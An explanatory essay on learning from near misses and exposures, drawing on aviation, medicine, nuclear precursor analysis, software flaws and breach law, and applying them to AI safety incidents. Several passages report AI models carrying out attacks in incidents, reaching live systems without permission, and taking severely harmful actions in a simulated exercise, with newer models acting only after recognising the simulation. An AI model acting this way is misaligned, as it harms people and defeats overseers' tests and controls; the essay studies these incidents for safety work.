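### Heinrich's triangle

Serious accidents are often too rare to calculate a useful rate, so safety managers have long hoped to learn about them from near misses. Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, published the best-known attempt in 1931. His triangle has 300 accidents without injury at the base, 29 minor injuries in the middle and one major injury at the top. If this ratio held everywhere, a company with 600 near misses could expect two major injuries, and halving the near misses would prevent one of them.

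This combines two claims. The first is that the ratio is fixed. The second, known as the common cause hypothesis, is that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes, so removing the causes of near misses also prevents accidents. The second claim could be true even if the ratio varied widely between workplaces.

A fixed ratio of near misses to serious harms is implausible because some hazards are more dangerous than others. Most slips on a wet floor cause at most a bruise, while a large gas leak that catches fire can kill everyone in the building. Suppose an AI company records 990 cases in which a chatbot gave a slightly wrong dose and ten in which an agent reached a live system without permission. Halving the dosing errors would cut the total from 1,000 to 505 without making the agents safer. The ratio also depends on what staff count as a near miss and how many they report.

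There is little evidence for the common cause hypothesis. For *Improving Healthcare-System Safety through Near Misses* (2022), Woodier, Burnett and colleagues reviewed 83 papers on safety-critical industries and interviewed 28 people in aviation, rail and shipping. They found no evidence that dealing with near misses prevents accidents. Most of the work they reviewed assumed that it did, often by generalising from Heinrich, and only a few studies showed an effect on safety. Woodier's doctoral thesis, *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses* (2023), added interviews from the nuclear industry and reached a similar conclusion. It also noted that nobody had validated the hypothesis for different types of patient-safety event.

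Near misses may still be useful. Few organisations had measured the effect of acting on them, and that effect is hard to isolate because organisations usually make many safety changes at once. Woodier and colleagues think near misses probably help as one source of information within a wider system for managing safety. In the industries they studied, companies could not investigate every near miss, so they investigated those with the highest risk and grouped the rest to look for trends. This approach departs from Heinrich because it treats some near misses as far more important than others.

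### Precursor analysis

Nuclear regulators take this further by estimating the probability that each event would lead to an accident. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how likely events at power plants were to end in damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong. Its analysts use a model of the plant that sets out the known routes to an accident, with a failure probability for each pump, valve, generator and human action along the way. An event counts as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

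The method covers both kinds of harmless event. When a disruption such as a loss of outside power occurs, analysts calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. This case corresponds to a near miss. When a safeguard was unavailable but no disruption occurred, they calculate how much the risk of core damage rose while it was out of action. This case is effectively an exposure window.

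In an invented example, a backup generator is out of order for 28 days at a plant that loses outside power about once in 30 years. The chance of losing outside power in that time is about 1 in 390. If the plant's other safeguards would then fail 1 time in 100, the chance of core damage during the window is about 1 in 39,000. Analysts subtract the small risk that would have existed with the generator working. The result is well above the threshold for a precursor, although outside power never failed and nobody at the plant noticed anything unusual.

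AI developers cannot yet do this calculation properly. They have no agreed model of the routes from a missing filter to a biological attack, or from a break-in during a test to some larger loss of control. They have little data on how often each safeguard fails, and it goes out of date as new AI models replace old ones. The safeguards may also fail together, as they did in the classifier gap, so multiplying their separate failure rates would underestimate the risk. Attackers may also wait for a safeguard to weaken, a problem that does not arise with random equipment failures such as a generator breaking down. Nuclear analysts' models can also leave out a route to an accident, but the analysts have decades of equipment records and reactors that change slowly.

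The nearest parallel is a rough calculation in Anthropic's August risk report of the danger from new kinds of biological weapon. As thezvi describes it, the report gives each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance per decade of being used. The combined chance per group ranges from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500, a 400-fold spread that does not include uncertainty about the number of groups. thezvi thinks several of the figures are too low. None of the three estimates refers to a particular safeguard, so it is not obvious which of them should change because of an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or by how much.

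Unlike nuclear engineers, AI developers can rerun parts of an event. One of the models in the July incidents stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most attempts, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models in roughly 30%. Precursor analysis needs conditional probabilities of this kind, though these cover only one step of a longer path. A large caveat is that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

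### When more reports mean fewer near misses

Many organisations count near-miss reports and track whether the number rises or falls. That number depends on both how many near misses occur and what share of them people notice and report. Suppose a company has 1,000 near misses in one year, and staff detect and report 5% of them. The next year it fixes several faults and improves its monitoring. Near misses fall to 600, but staff now detect and report 20% of them. The published count more than doubles, from 50 to 120, even though the company had 40% fewer near misses.

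The reverse is more worrying, because a company that cut back its monitoring could present a fall in reports from 120 to 50 as progress even if near misses had risen from 600 to 1,000. A regulator or customer who judged companies by the number of reports might give the best rating to the company with the worst monitoring.

If the share of near misses that staff report is known, dividing the number of reports by that share gives the true number. Here, 50 divided by 5% is 1,000 for the first year, and 120 divided by 20% is 600 for the second. In practice the share is uncertain. If staff were known only to have reported between 10% and 30% of near misses in the second year, the true number could be anywhere from 400 to 1,200, and nobody could tell whether it had risen or fallen from the first year's 1,000. Woodier and colleagues found under-reporting in every industry they studied. In drug safety,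 where doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily, guidance for companies advises against using the rate of such reports to state how common a side effect is.

A count of zero needs to be interpreted just as carefully. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglaries in a city. If 99% of residents respond and none reports a burglary, burglary is probably rare, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. An AI company that has received no reports of near misses needs to say how many teams could have sent one.

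Two separate searches can help estimate what share of near misses has been found. If one team finds 60 near misses, a second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's cases. If it also found half of all cases, the true total is about 100, and the two teams together have found 80. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The method works only if the searches are independent. Two language models trained on similar data may overlook the same cases, which would make the estimated total too low and the estimated share too high.

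### How people read a near miss

Even an accurate record can mislead people if they take the absence of harm as a sign of success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this with scenarios based on space missions. In one experiment, all participants read about the same decisions by the manager of an unmanned spacecraft, but were told either that the mission succeeded, that it failed, or that it escaped disaster only by luck. They rated the manager about as highly after a lucky escape as after a success, and much higher than after a failure.

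In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through a likely dust storm or wait. Some learned of near misses, in which rovers had come through earlier storms undamaged. These participants were more willing to drive on than those without this information because the near misses made the danger feel smaller, although both groups had the same figures for the chance of damage.

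Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Participants in the rover experiment already knew the odds, so earlier luck should not have affected their choice. When the odds are unknown, a period without harm is some evidence that the risk is low, but often not much. For example, one estimate might be that 1 in 100,000 contractors would misuse a model, and another that 1 in 200,000 would. Finding no misuse among 50,000 contractors, even with perfect detection, should reduce the odds in favour of the higher estimate by only about 22%. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

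People's response to a near miss also seems to depend on how they understand it. Woodier and colleagues cite later work by Dillon and others that distinguishes near misses that look like resilience, because harm was avoided, from those that look like vulnerability, because harm almost happened. In experiments by the same group, near misses that drew attention to vulnerability made people more cautious. Anthropic could truthfully describe the classifier gap as eleven months in which it found no clearly concerning misuse, or in which a malicious person could probably have got a job with access to the unfiltered models. The experiments suggest that people who read only the first description would be less likely to support spending money to prevent another gap.

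## Near-miss reporting in aviation and medicine

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountaintop in Virginia as it approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. All 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before they reached the part of the approach where that height was safe. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place, narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely.

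That airline was United, according to a presentation by NASA (2021). United shared the episode with its own pilots, but NASA says no system existed for passing the details to other airlines. AOPA's *Secret is safe*, an article from an American pilots' association, says instead that United did report the near miss, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, said it did not know what to do with the information. In both accounts, the warning apparently never reached TWA's pilots.

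The FAA launched a reporting programme in 1975 and promised to waive some penalties for people who reported promptly. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, people in aviation were still wary of reporting to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

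### How a report travels through the aviation system

Anyone can file a report about anything from a confusing runway sign to a near collision. Koteskey and Hooey (2024), in *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events*, counted 131,224 reports in the year to September 2024. Airline pilots sent 52% of them, flight attendants 16% and general aviation pilots, who include private flyers, 14%. Air traffic controllers and mechanics each sent about 3%.

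Each ASRS form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen every report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached, group reports of the same event, and sometimes telephone a reporter for more detail. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved and select some reports for detailed coding and a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

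The returned strip lets the reporter claim limited immunity. Suppose a pilot climbs through an assigned altitude by mistake, and the FAA finds out from radar. The FAA may still rule that the pilot broke the regulations. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or within ten days of when the pilot noticed it or should have noticed it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Because the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, a pilot generally cannot use the waiver twice in five years.

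The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. The FAA also may not use the report itself as evidence against anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. Because accidents are excluded, the protection applies only to near misses and other violations that did not end in an accident.

Most ASRS reports now reach NASA through airlines' own reporting schemes. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing that justifies the paperwork, estimates that airlines will forward 107,100 of the 126,000 reports expected in a year (85%). It also argues that people trust the system because they report to NASA rather than to an employer or regulator. For most reports, this is now only partly true, because the employer sees the report first.

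When analysts spot a hazard, they remove identifying details and send an alert to an organisation that can fix it. A 2023 alert concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the required standard but could be hard to see in bad weather. It agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use. NASA cannot order such changes. Besides sending alerts, NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of extracts from reports, which gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

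### What aviation reports can and cannot show

The reports often contain information that no instrument records. One of Koteskey and Hooey's cases involved a small jet that flew too low in heavy turbulence. The copilot wrote that the captain had become fixated on the autopilot and not responded to repeated advice to climb. The other account gave poor communication with the copilot and noise in the cockpit as the causes. Radar could show that the jet was too low but not why the crew had failed to correct it. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, another NASA paper, argues for such systems mainly on the grounds that they make it possible to ask why a person made an error.

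These reports are much less useful for measuring how often errors happen. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* relays NASA's warning about a set of 50 drone reports, which is that it is hard to infer how common any problem is because people chose whether to report. NASA also does not check whether the reports are accurate, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. On a page about the same database, the FAA gives the example of turbulence, where even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. The FAA advises against using the database for trends in general, but considers it potentially very effective for identifying hazards.

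A count of reports can still provide a minimum number of events. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, quotes NASA's example of 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994. NASA concluded that at least this many overshoots had occurred, and probably many more. This reasoning doesn't depend on the reporting rate, but it assumes that the reports are broadly true and that analysts have merged duplicates. A minimum of about 4,900 overshoots a year is enough to justify looking for a remedy. Report counts can't establish whether the remedy worked, however, because reports may fall even if overshoots do not.

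### How medicine borrowed the idea

Doctors began to study these systems seriously in the 1990s. For *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small (2000) searched the literature and interviewed the directors of reporting systems outside medicine. They reviewed 25 systems and described 12, from aviation, NASA's own operations, nuclear power, and petrochemical and steel production. The federal government had set up seven of the 12, but participation was voluntary. Ten were confidential, meaning that the people running them knew who had filed each report but protected that person's identity, and two were anonymous.

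Barach and Small saw advantages in both confidential and anonymous reporting. Analysts cannot contact an anonymous reporter for more details, and anonymous reports may be less reliable. But a new system may need anonymity until people trust it and see practical results. They also listed what successful systems had in common: as much immunity as practical, confidentiality, independent experts to analyse the reports, rapid feedback, an easy form and steady support from leaders.

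They wrote that near misses occur 3 to 300 times as often as harmful events, which gives analysts more data. People also have less reason to fear legal liability when they report a near miss, and a near miss shows how someone recovered from an error as well as how it began. But their case also depended on near misses and harmful events having the same causes, a hypothesis for which Woodier and colleagues later found little support. Much of the rest of their case came from directors describing their own systems. The directors could explain how the systems worked, but were less able to judge impartially whether they were worth the money.

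The US health department later produced standard reporting forms, called the Common Formats, which cover incidents, near misses and unsafe conditions. According to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the department's inspector general (HHS OIG), hospitals can send the completed forms to outside bodies called Patient Safety Organizations, which combine reports from many hospitals and recommend improvements. An unsafe condition is close to an exposure, such as the chatbot's missing filter. The boundary between near misses and unsafe conditions is blurry even in official use, since the inspector general describes near misses as "circumstances that have the capacity to cause harm", which would fit unsafe conditions equally well.

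### How much harm hospital reports capture

To measure what a reporting system misses, researchers need another way of finding events. The inspector general's staff used the medical records of a random sample of 780 older or disabled patients who were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders looked for signs of harm in the records, and doctors then examined 420 suspicious cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspector general asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained each event, and received answers about 293.

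The hospitals had captured 40 of the events, or about 14%. The rate was no higher for serious harm, as staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from excessive bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. The true capture rate may have been somewhat higher, because the hospitals were answering two years later and might have lost some reports or been reluctant to release them.

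Hospital administrators thought staff had not realised that they should report 62% of all the events, an explanation they gave more often than fear of punishment. Some harms were known side effects, for example, and others involved no obvious mistake. A further 25% of events were of types that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters. A hospital that set its priorities by counting reports would therefore have focused too much on falls and too little on catheters.

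The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018 but counted more ways of capturing an event, as the figures in Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* show. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, although the title of the later report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, suggests a large improvement since 2012. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) treats the change as an improvement.

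| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events with answers | 293, from 189 hospitals | 266, from 154 hospitals |
| What counted as capture | An entry in an incident reporting system | An entry in an incident reporting or other surveillance system |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |
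| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

In the later study, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Hospitals may therefore have become better at searching for harm, with little change in how often staff report it. The definite capture rate was also only 35%, and would be about half (51%) if the hospitals had captured every unclear case. Narrow definitions were still a problem, as staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

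Some events go unreported even when the law requires reporting. According to Fierce Healthcare, the hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to the federal government or a state, but reported five. A September 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay, although such falls are about as easy to recognise as any harm in medicine.

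All these studies measured reports of harm, because harm usually leaves evidence in a patient's records. The same method would overlook many near misses. If a pharmacist corrects a prescription before the patient takes anything, the record may show only the correct dose. This makes it harder to establish what share of near misses hospital staff report. The share is probably lower than for harm, because staff often fail to recognise even actual harm as something to report.

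### Whether near-miss reporting reduces harm

NASA, which runs the best-known reporting system, calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable". It points to changes that the reports helped bring about, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities at critical stages of a flight. These changes are good evidence that people used the reports, but weaker evidence that the reports reduced deaths, because aircraft, training and air traffic control were also changing.

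In medicine, Barach and Small had few measurements of the benefits of reporting systems in 2000. They wrote that experts believed the systems had contributed to low accident rates, and that directors considered them cost-effective. They said future research, including long-term studies of injuries, would have to establish the benefits for health care. Cooper and colleagues later looked for evidence of reduced harm and found little, as did Woodier and colleagues.

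These disappointing results may mean that organisations can learn little about serious harm from near misses, as critics of Heinrich's triangle would expect, or that they can learn plenty but rarely act on it. The inspector general's figures support the second explanation, at least for hospitals. In the 2012 study, 293 harm events led to 40 reports, which led to five policy changes. A system that changes policy after fewer than 2% of known harms is unlikely to reduce harm measurably, however good the information in the reports.

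That does not show that near-miss reporting would work if hospitals acted on reports more often. A fair test would compare hospitals that investigate most of their near misses with similar hospitals that investigate few. It would measure harm from medical records rather than staff reports, because a hospital that encouraged reporting could otherwise appear to become more dangerous. Until someone runs such a test on a large scale, the evidence shows at most that reports can reveal particular hazards, like the markings at Los Angeles, that somebody can then fix.

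### A legal duty to report dangerous malfunctions

US law requires makers of medical devices to report some near misses. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* explains that they must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be "likely to cause or contribute to" such harm.

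Suppose an infusion pump delivers a drug at ten times the set rate, and a nurse notices and stops it before the patient is harmed. The maker must still report the fault if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury next time, when there may be no nurse in the room. This rule largely removes luck from the decision, and the maker doesn't have to judge how close the patient came to harm.

The word "likely" makes the rule narrower than the OECD's definition of a hazard, which includes anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. The rule suits faults that would often injure someone, but it can exclude rare disasters. Under a similar rule, the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers would fall below the threshold if another such gap would most probably pass without an attack, however many people an attack might kill.

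The rule also depends on someone recognising a malfunction, which is harder with AI. A pump that delivers ten times the set rate has plainly failed. Software that reads scans will miss some tumours even when it works as designed, so a doctor or manufacturer may see one missed tumour as an ordinary error. A fault may become apparent only when someone compares hundreds of scans, and a single hospital may not have enough of them.

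*General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's reports on about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023. It concluded that the existing system is inadequate for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

The TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, illustrates the problem. Its maker announced in 2021 that it had added AI. According to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), which carries findings from Reuters, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the device's roughly three years on the market before the change. After the change it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, roughly nine times as many per year, and at least ten patients were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

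The increase is large enough to deserve an investigation, but it does not show that the AI caused it. Surgeons may have used the device in far more operations, and the published figures do not include the number of operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* cautions that FDA reports may be incomplete and are not meant to establish causes. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. The current manufacturer, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using the device when something went wrong. To determine whether the AI was responsible, investigators would need the number of operations with each version of the software and a record of what the software displayed during the operations that went wrong.

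In a study reported by MedTech Dive, about 43% of recalls of AI medical devices took place within a year of FDA authorisation. The study's lead author, Tinglong Dai, said that the vast majority of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials, which the FDA does not require for most AI devices. Without a trial, serious faults may first appear in ordinary use, so a good reporting system matters more. Recalls don't measure how well the present system works, though, because a fault that nobody reports or otherwise discovers will not lead to a recall.

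### Why some systems work better than others

Aviation receives so many reports partly because people trust the reporting system. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it. When the US government asked for comments on the system in 2025, it received 640, which NASA describes as overwhelmingly supportive. The commenters are not a representative sample, but Barach and Small also noted that aviation reporting had fallen markedly when trust weakened.

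Confidentiality also limits follow-up, because an investigator cannot go back to the reporter with new questions once NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, an engineering paper, describes an FAA and NASA evaluation which found that the system, including its alerts, needed improvement. It names the limits that immunity and confidentiality impose as a major factor in how much progress was possible. The same protections would make the system a poor tool for holding a company to account.

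People also need to see that their reports lead to changes. Lean Blog cites research by Ethan Burris at the University of Texas, who distinguishes keeping quiet at work for fear of punishment from keeping quiet in the belief that speaking up will change nothing. According to the blog, the inspector general's 2025 findings mostly reflect the second reason. That is plausible, but the inspector general's study drew on explanations from hospitals, which may not know, or may not want to say, that their staff are afraid.

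Action can also address the wrong problem. Lean Blog describes a hospital laboratory that lost three specimens in one day. The hospital's first analysis recommended retraining the technologist. The laboratory's director looked further and found that the team was short-staffed, had no standard way to warn others when that happened, and was working to an artificial deadline. Retraining would have let the hospital close the case without fixing any of these problems.

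Finding such causes takes skilled analysts. NASA employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and pays about $3 million a year to process the reports. For 126,000 reports, that is about $24 each, which is enough only because analysts screen most reports quickly and don't study them in detail. From 2014 to 2023, the system received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. Before 2014, it issued about one for every 190. The totals are consistent with analysts being overstretched, but also with airlines forwarding more routine or duplicate reports.

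Hospitals would face a harder version of this problem if they took near misses seriously. In the 2025 study, hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured harm events for which the inspector general had enough information. Barach and Small's range starts at three near misses for every harmful event, so a hospital that captured them all would have at least four times as many events to consider, and about 300 times as many at the top of the range. It would have to study only a small share of its reports in depth, as NASA does, which makes the skill of the people who first screen them especially important.

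## How computer security records exposures and near misses

Hospital reporting depends on staff noticing that something has gone wrong, but computer security also records flaws that no attacker has ever used. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software and hardware flaws, includes them, so it is in effect a register of exposures. Each entry has a number so that software makers, hospitals and researchers can be sure they mean the same flaw. Breach-notification laws cover another kind of exposure, personal data left open to strangers. Security specialists would also like to hear about attacks that did no damage, but companies rarely report them.

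### From discovery to patch

A flaw usually starts as a programming mistake that goes unnoticed for months or years. A researcher who finds the flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days, for publishing the details. The maker writes a patch (a corrected version) and ideally releases it on the day the CVE entry appears. Customers remain exposed until they install it.

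Suppose a hospital installs a program with a hidden flaw on 1 January 2024. A researcher reports the flaw on 1 March 2026, the maker publishes a patch on 30 April, and the hospital installs the patch on 30 May. The maker took 60 days to fix the flaw, but the hospital's exposure window lasted almost 29 months. The last 30 days were probably the most dangerous, because by then anyone could read about the flaw.

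Attackers often move faster than that hospital. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws whose exploitation first came to light in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them by the day the CVE entry appeared. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) gives an average of five days for 2025. The two figures almost certainly describe different sets of flaws. Garrity's set includes flaws of any age, some of which attackers began exploiting long after publication.

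The public list also lags behind what researchers have found. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that, through its Project Glasswing programme, its model Claude had identified 23,019 possible flaws in other organisations' software. Garrity could match only 126 of them to CVE entries by the middle of the year. The figure had reached 442 by 9 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Some of the rest may be duplicates or false alarms, but others are presumably real flaws still waiting for a patch.

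Publishing a flaw can prompt attacks. On 8 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. It also set up decoy copies of the program in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours and made more than 1,000 attacks on the decoys over the next 23 days.

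Security researchers accept this risk because customers can't protect themselves against a flaw they have never heard of. That argument is weaker when a company runs the faulty system on its own computers, because it can close the gap without any action by customers, and such faults often get no CVE entry. Anthropic's missing biological classifiers were a fault of this type, which the company fixed by switching the classifiers on. The main reason to publish a record of that gap is that other developers, regulators and the public can learn from it. Publishing is also less dangerous, since attackers cannot use a closed gap.

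### What an exploitation rate of 1.4% means

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year. Another tally, which Cornelißen also quotes, was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. It says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

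Garrity's 1.4% figure for the first half of 2026 is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited divided by the number of flaws published in the same six months. Many of the exploited flaws had been public for more than six months, so the figure is not the chance that a newly published flaw will be used in an attack. When the number of published flaws is growing quickly, this method understates that chance.

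For example, suppose attackers exploit 2% of flaws, always exactly a year after publication. Researchers publish 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next. During the second year, attackers exploit 1,000 of the first year's flaws. Dividing 1,000 by the second year's 100,000 flaws gives 1%, half the true rate.

Something like this may be happening now. The ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Over the most recent six months, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and published flaws by 45%. Garrity cautions that exploitation often comes to light months or years after publication, so it is too early to say whether attacks will catch up.

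Following one batch of flaws over time avoids the mismatch. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 had known exploitation within 31 days, much the same as in the two previous years. This is decent evidence that the large increase in new flaws has not yet produced a matching increase in early attacks. It does not show how many of these flaws attackers will have used by 2028.

The share of flaws counted as exploited can vary greatly with the method, even for a single year. CyberScoop reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) lists 884 exploited flaws for 2025, presumably because it includes older ones. Dividing 884 by the year's 48,150 new entries would give 1.8%.

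The number of exploited flaws recorded also depends on who is counting. Google's researchers found 141 between January and August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*), while VulnCheck found 495 in the first six months. The US government's list of exploited flaws included none of the OpenEMR flaws in early December, despite the attacks on VulnCheck's decoys. An organisation that relied on that list would have thought those flaws had not been exploited.

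The number of published flaws is also a problematic denominator. The team that maintains the core of the Linux operating system gives CVE numbers to many ordinary bugs, on the grounds that any bug might turn out to affect security. Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, points out that the team knows some of these are not real vulnerabilities, and that it was the third-largest source of new entries in 2025. More organisations can now issue numbers as well, so the list would have grown even if software had not changed. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows published and exploited flaws side by side but does not divide one by the other.

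That seems too strict, since the ratio is useful for some purposes. A hospital with thousands of unpatched flaws can reasonably start with those attackers are known to use, provided it also considers which of its systems are reachable from the internet and how much damage a break-in would do. The ratio also allows a rough comparison between groups of flaws. Garrity found that 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, were known to have been exploited. Chance variation alone gives a range of about 0.7% to 2.2%, so there is no sign yet that these flaws are unusually dangerous, though many are recent.

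None of these figures measures harm. An attack on a decoy counts as exploitation even though the decoy holds no patients' records, and a flaw in a popular program counts only once even if it lets attackers into thousands of organisations. The 1.4% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of how often exposures in AI systems lead to harm.

### When open data counts as a breach

A company may also leave personal data where strangers can reach it. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) notes that if a journalist found sensitive personal data in open cloud storage, this would probably count as an incident under various laws, even if no attacker was involved. But the laws differ on what the company must establish before it can decide not to disclose the exposure.

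Under the US federal rule for health data, an organisation must treat an improper disclosure of data it held as a breach unless it can demonstrate a low probability that someone compromised the information. Its assessment must cover at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data were, who received or used them, whether anyone acquired or viewed them, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. Before 2013, organisations had to notify patients only if they judged the risk of harm to be significant.

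Even this rule may not cover a database that was open but never visited, because in 2021 a US appeals court interpreted "disclosure" as requiring that someone outside the organisation received the information. The case concerned a cancer centre that had lost unencrypted devices.

Under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company must notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It does not have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must generally also tell the people affected. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it decides not to report, and the regulator can inspect that record.

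US state laws often set a test that is easier for companies to pass. Under California's general breach law, a business must notify residents if an unauthorised person acquired their unencrypted data, or the business reasonably believes that one did. New York's law also covers unauthorised access, such as viewing data without copying it.

An invented example shows how much the test matters. A clinic leaves a database with the names and diagnoses of 10,000 patients open to the internet from 1 April to 31 May, a window of 60 days. A security researcher finds it, looks at a few records and tells the clinic, which closes access the same day. The clinic's server keeps access logs for only 20 days, so there is no record of who visited in the first 40 days. The logs for the last 20 days show no visitor except the researcher.

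A single intrusion on a random day would have had a one-in-three chance of appearing in the surviving logs. If the clinic put the chance that an intruder had copied the data at 30% before reading the logs, it should lower that to about 22% after finding nothing. The table applies each test to the clinic, leaving aside some states' special rules for medical providers.

| Test | What the clinic must decide | Effect of the missing 40 days | Likely result |
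|---|---|---|---|
| US health-data rule | Can it demonstrate a low probability of compromise? | Counts against the clinic | It notifies all 10,000 patients, the government and probably local media |
| GDPR Article 33 | Is a risk to the patients unlikely? | Makes "unlikely" hard to defend for diagnoses | It notifies the regulator, and perhaps the patients |
| California's general test | Does it reasonably believe that an unauthorised person acquired the data? | Leaves no sign of an intruder | It may decide to tell nobody |

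The facts are identical in each row, but the missing logs hurt the clinic under the health-data rule and help it under California's general test. A company subject only to the Californian test therefore has a reason to keep fewer logs. Under the health-data rule, it has a reason to keep complete logs, because they may be the only way to show that no stranger opened the database. Twenty days is also a short time to keep them, given that organisations take 181 days on average to discover a data breach, according to an IBM estimate cited in *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026).

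A presumption of breach has drawbacks too. Many of the 10,000 letters would go to people whose records nobody had touched, and patients who receive several such letters may stop reading them. The presumption suits data whose exposure could do lasting damage, such as diagnoses, better than data that hardly anyone would want to steal.

### Exposures that outsiders found at AI companies

In September 2023 the security company Wiz disclosed that AI researchers at Microsoft had shared training data through a link that gave access to far more than they intended. The link exposed 38 terabytes of files, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages, and let visitors change or delete them. The researchers had posted it on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in July 2020, and in October 2021 they extended its expiry date to 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22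 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days later, almost three years after it was posted.

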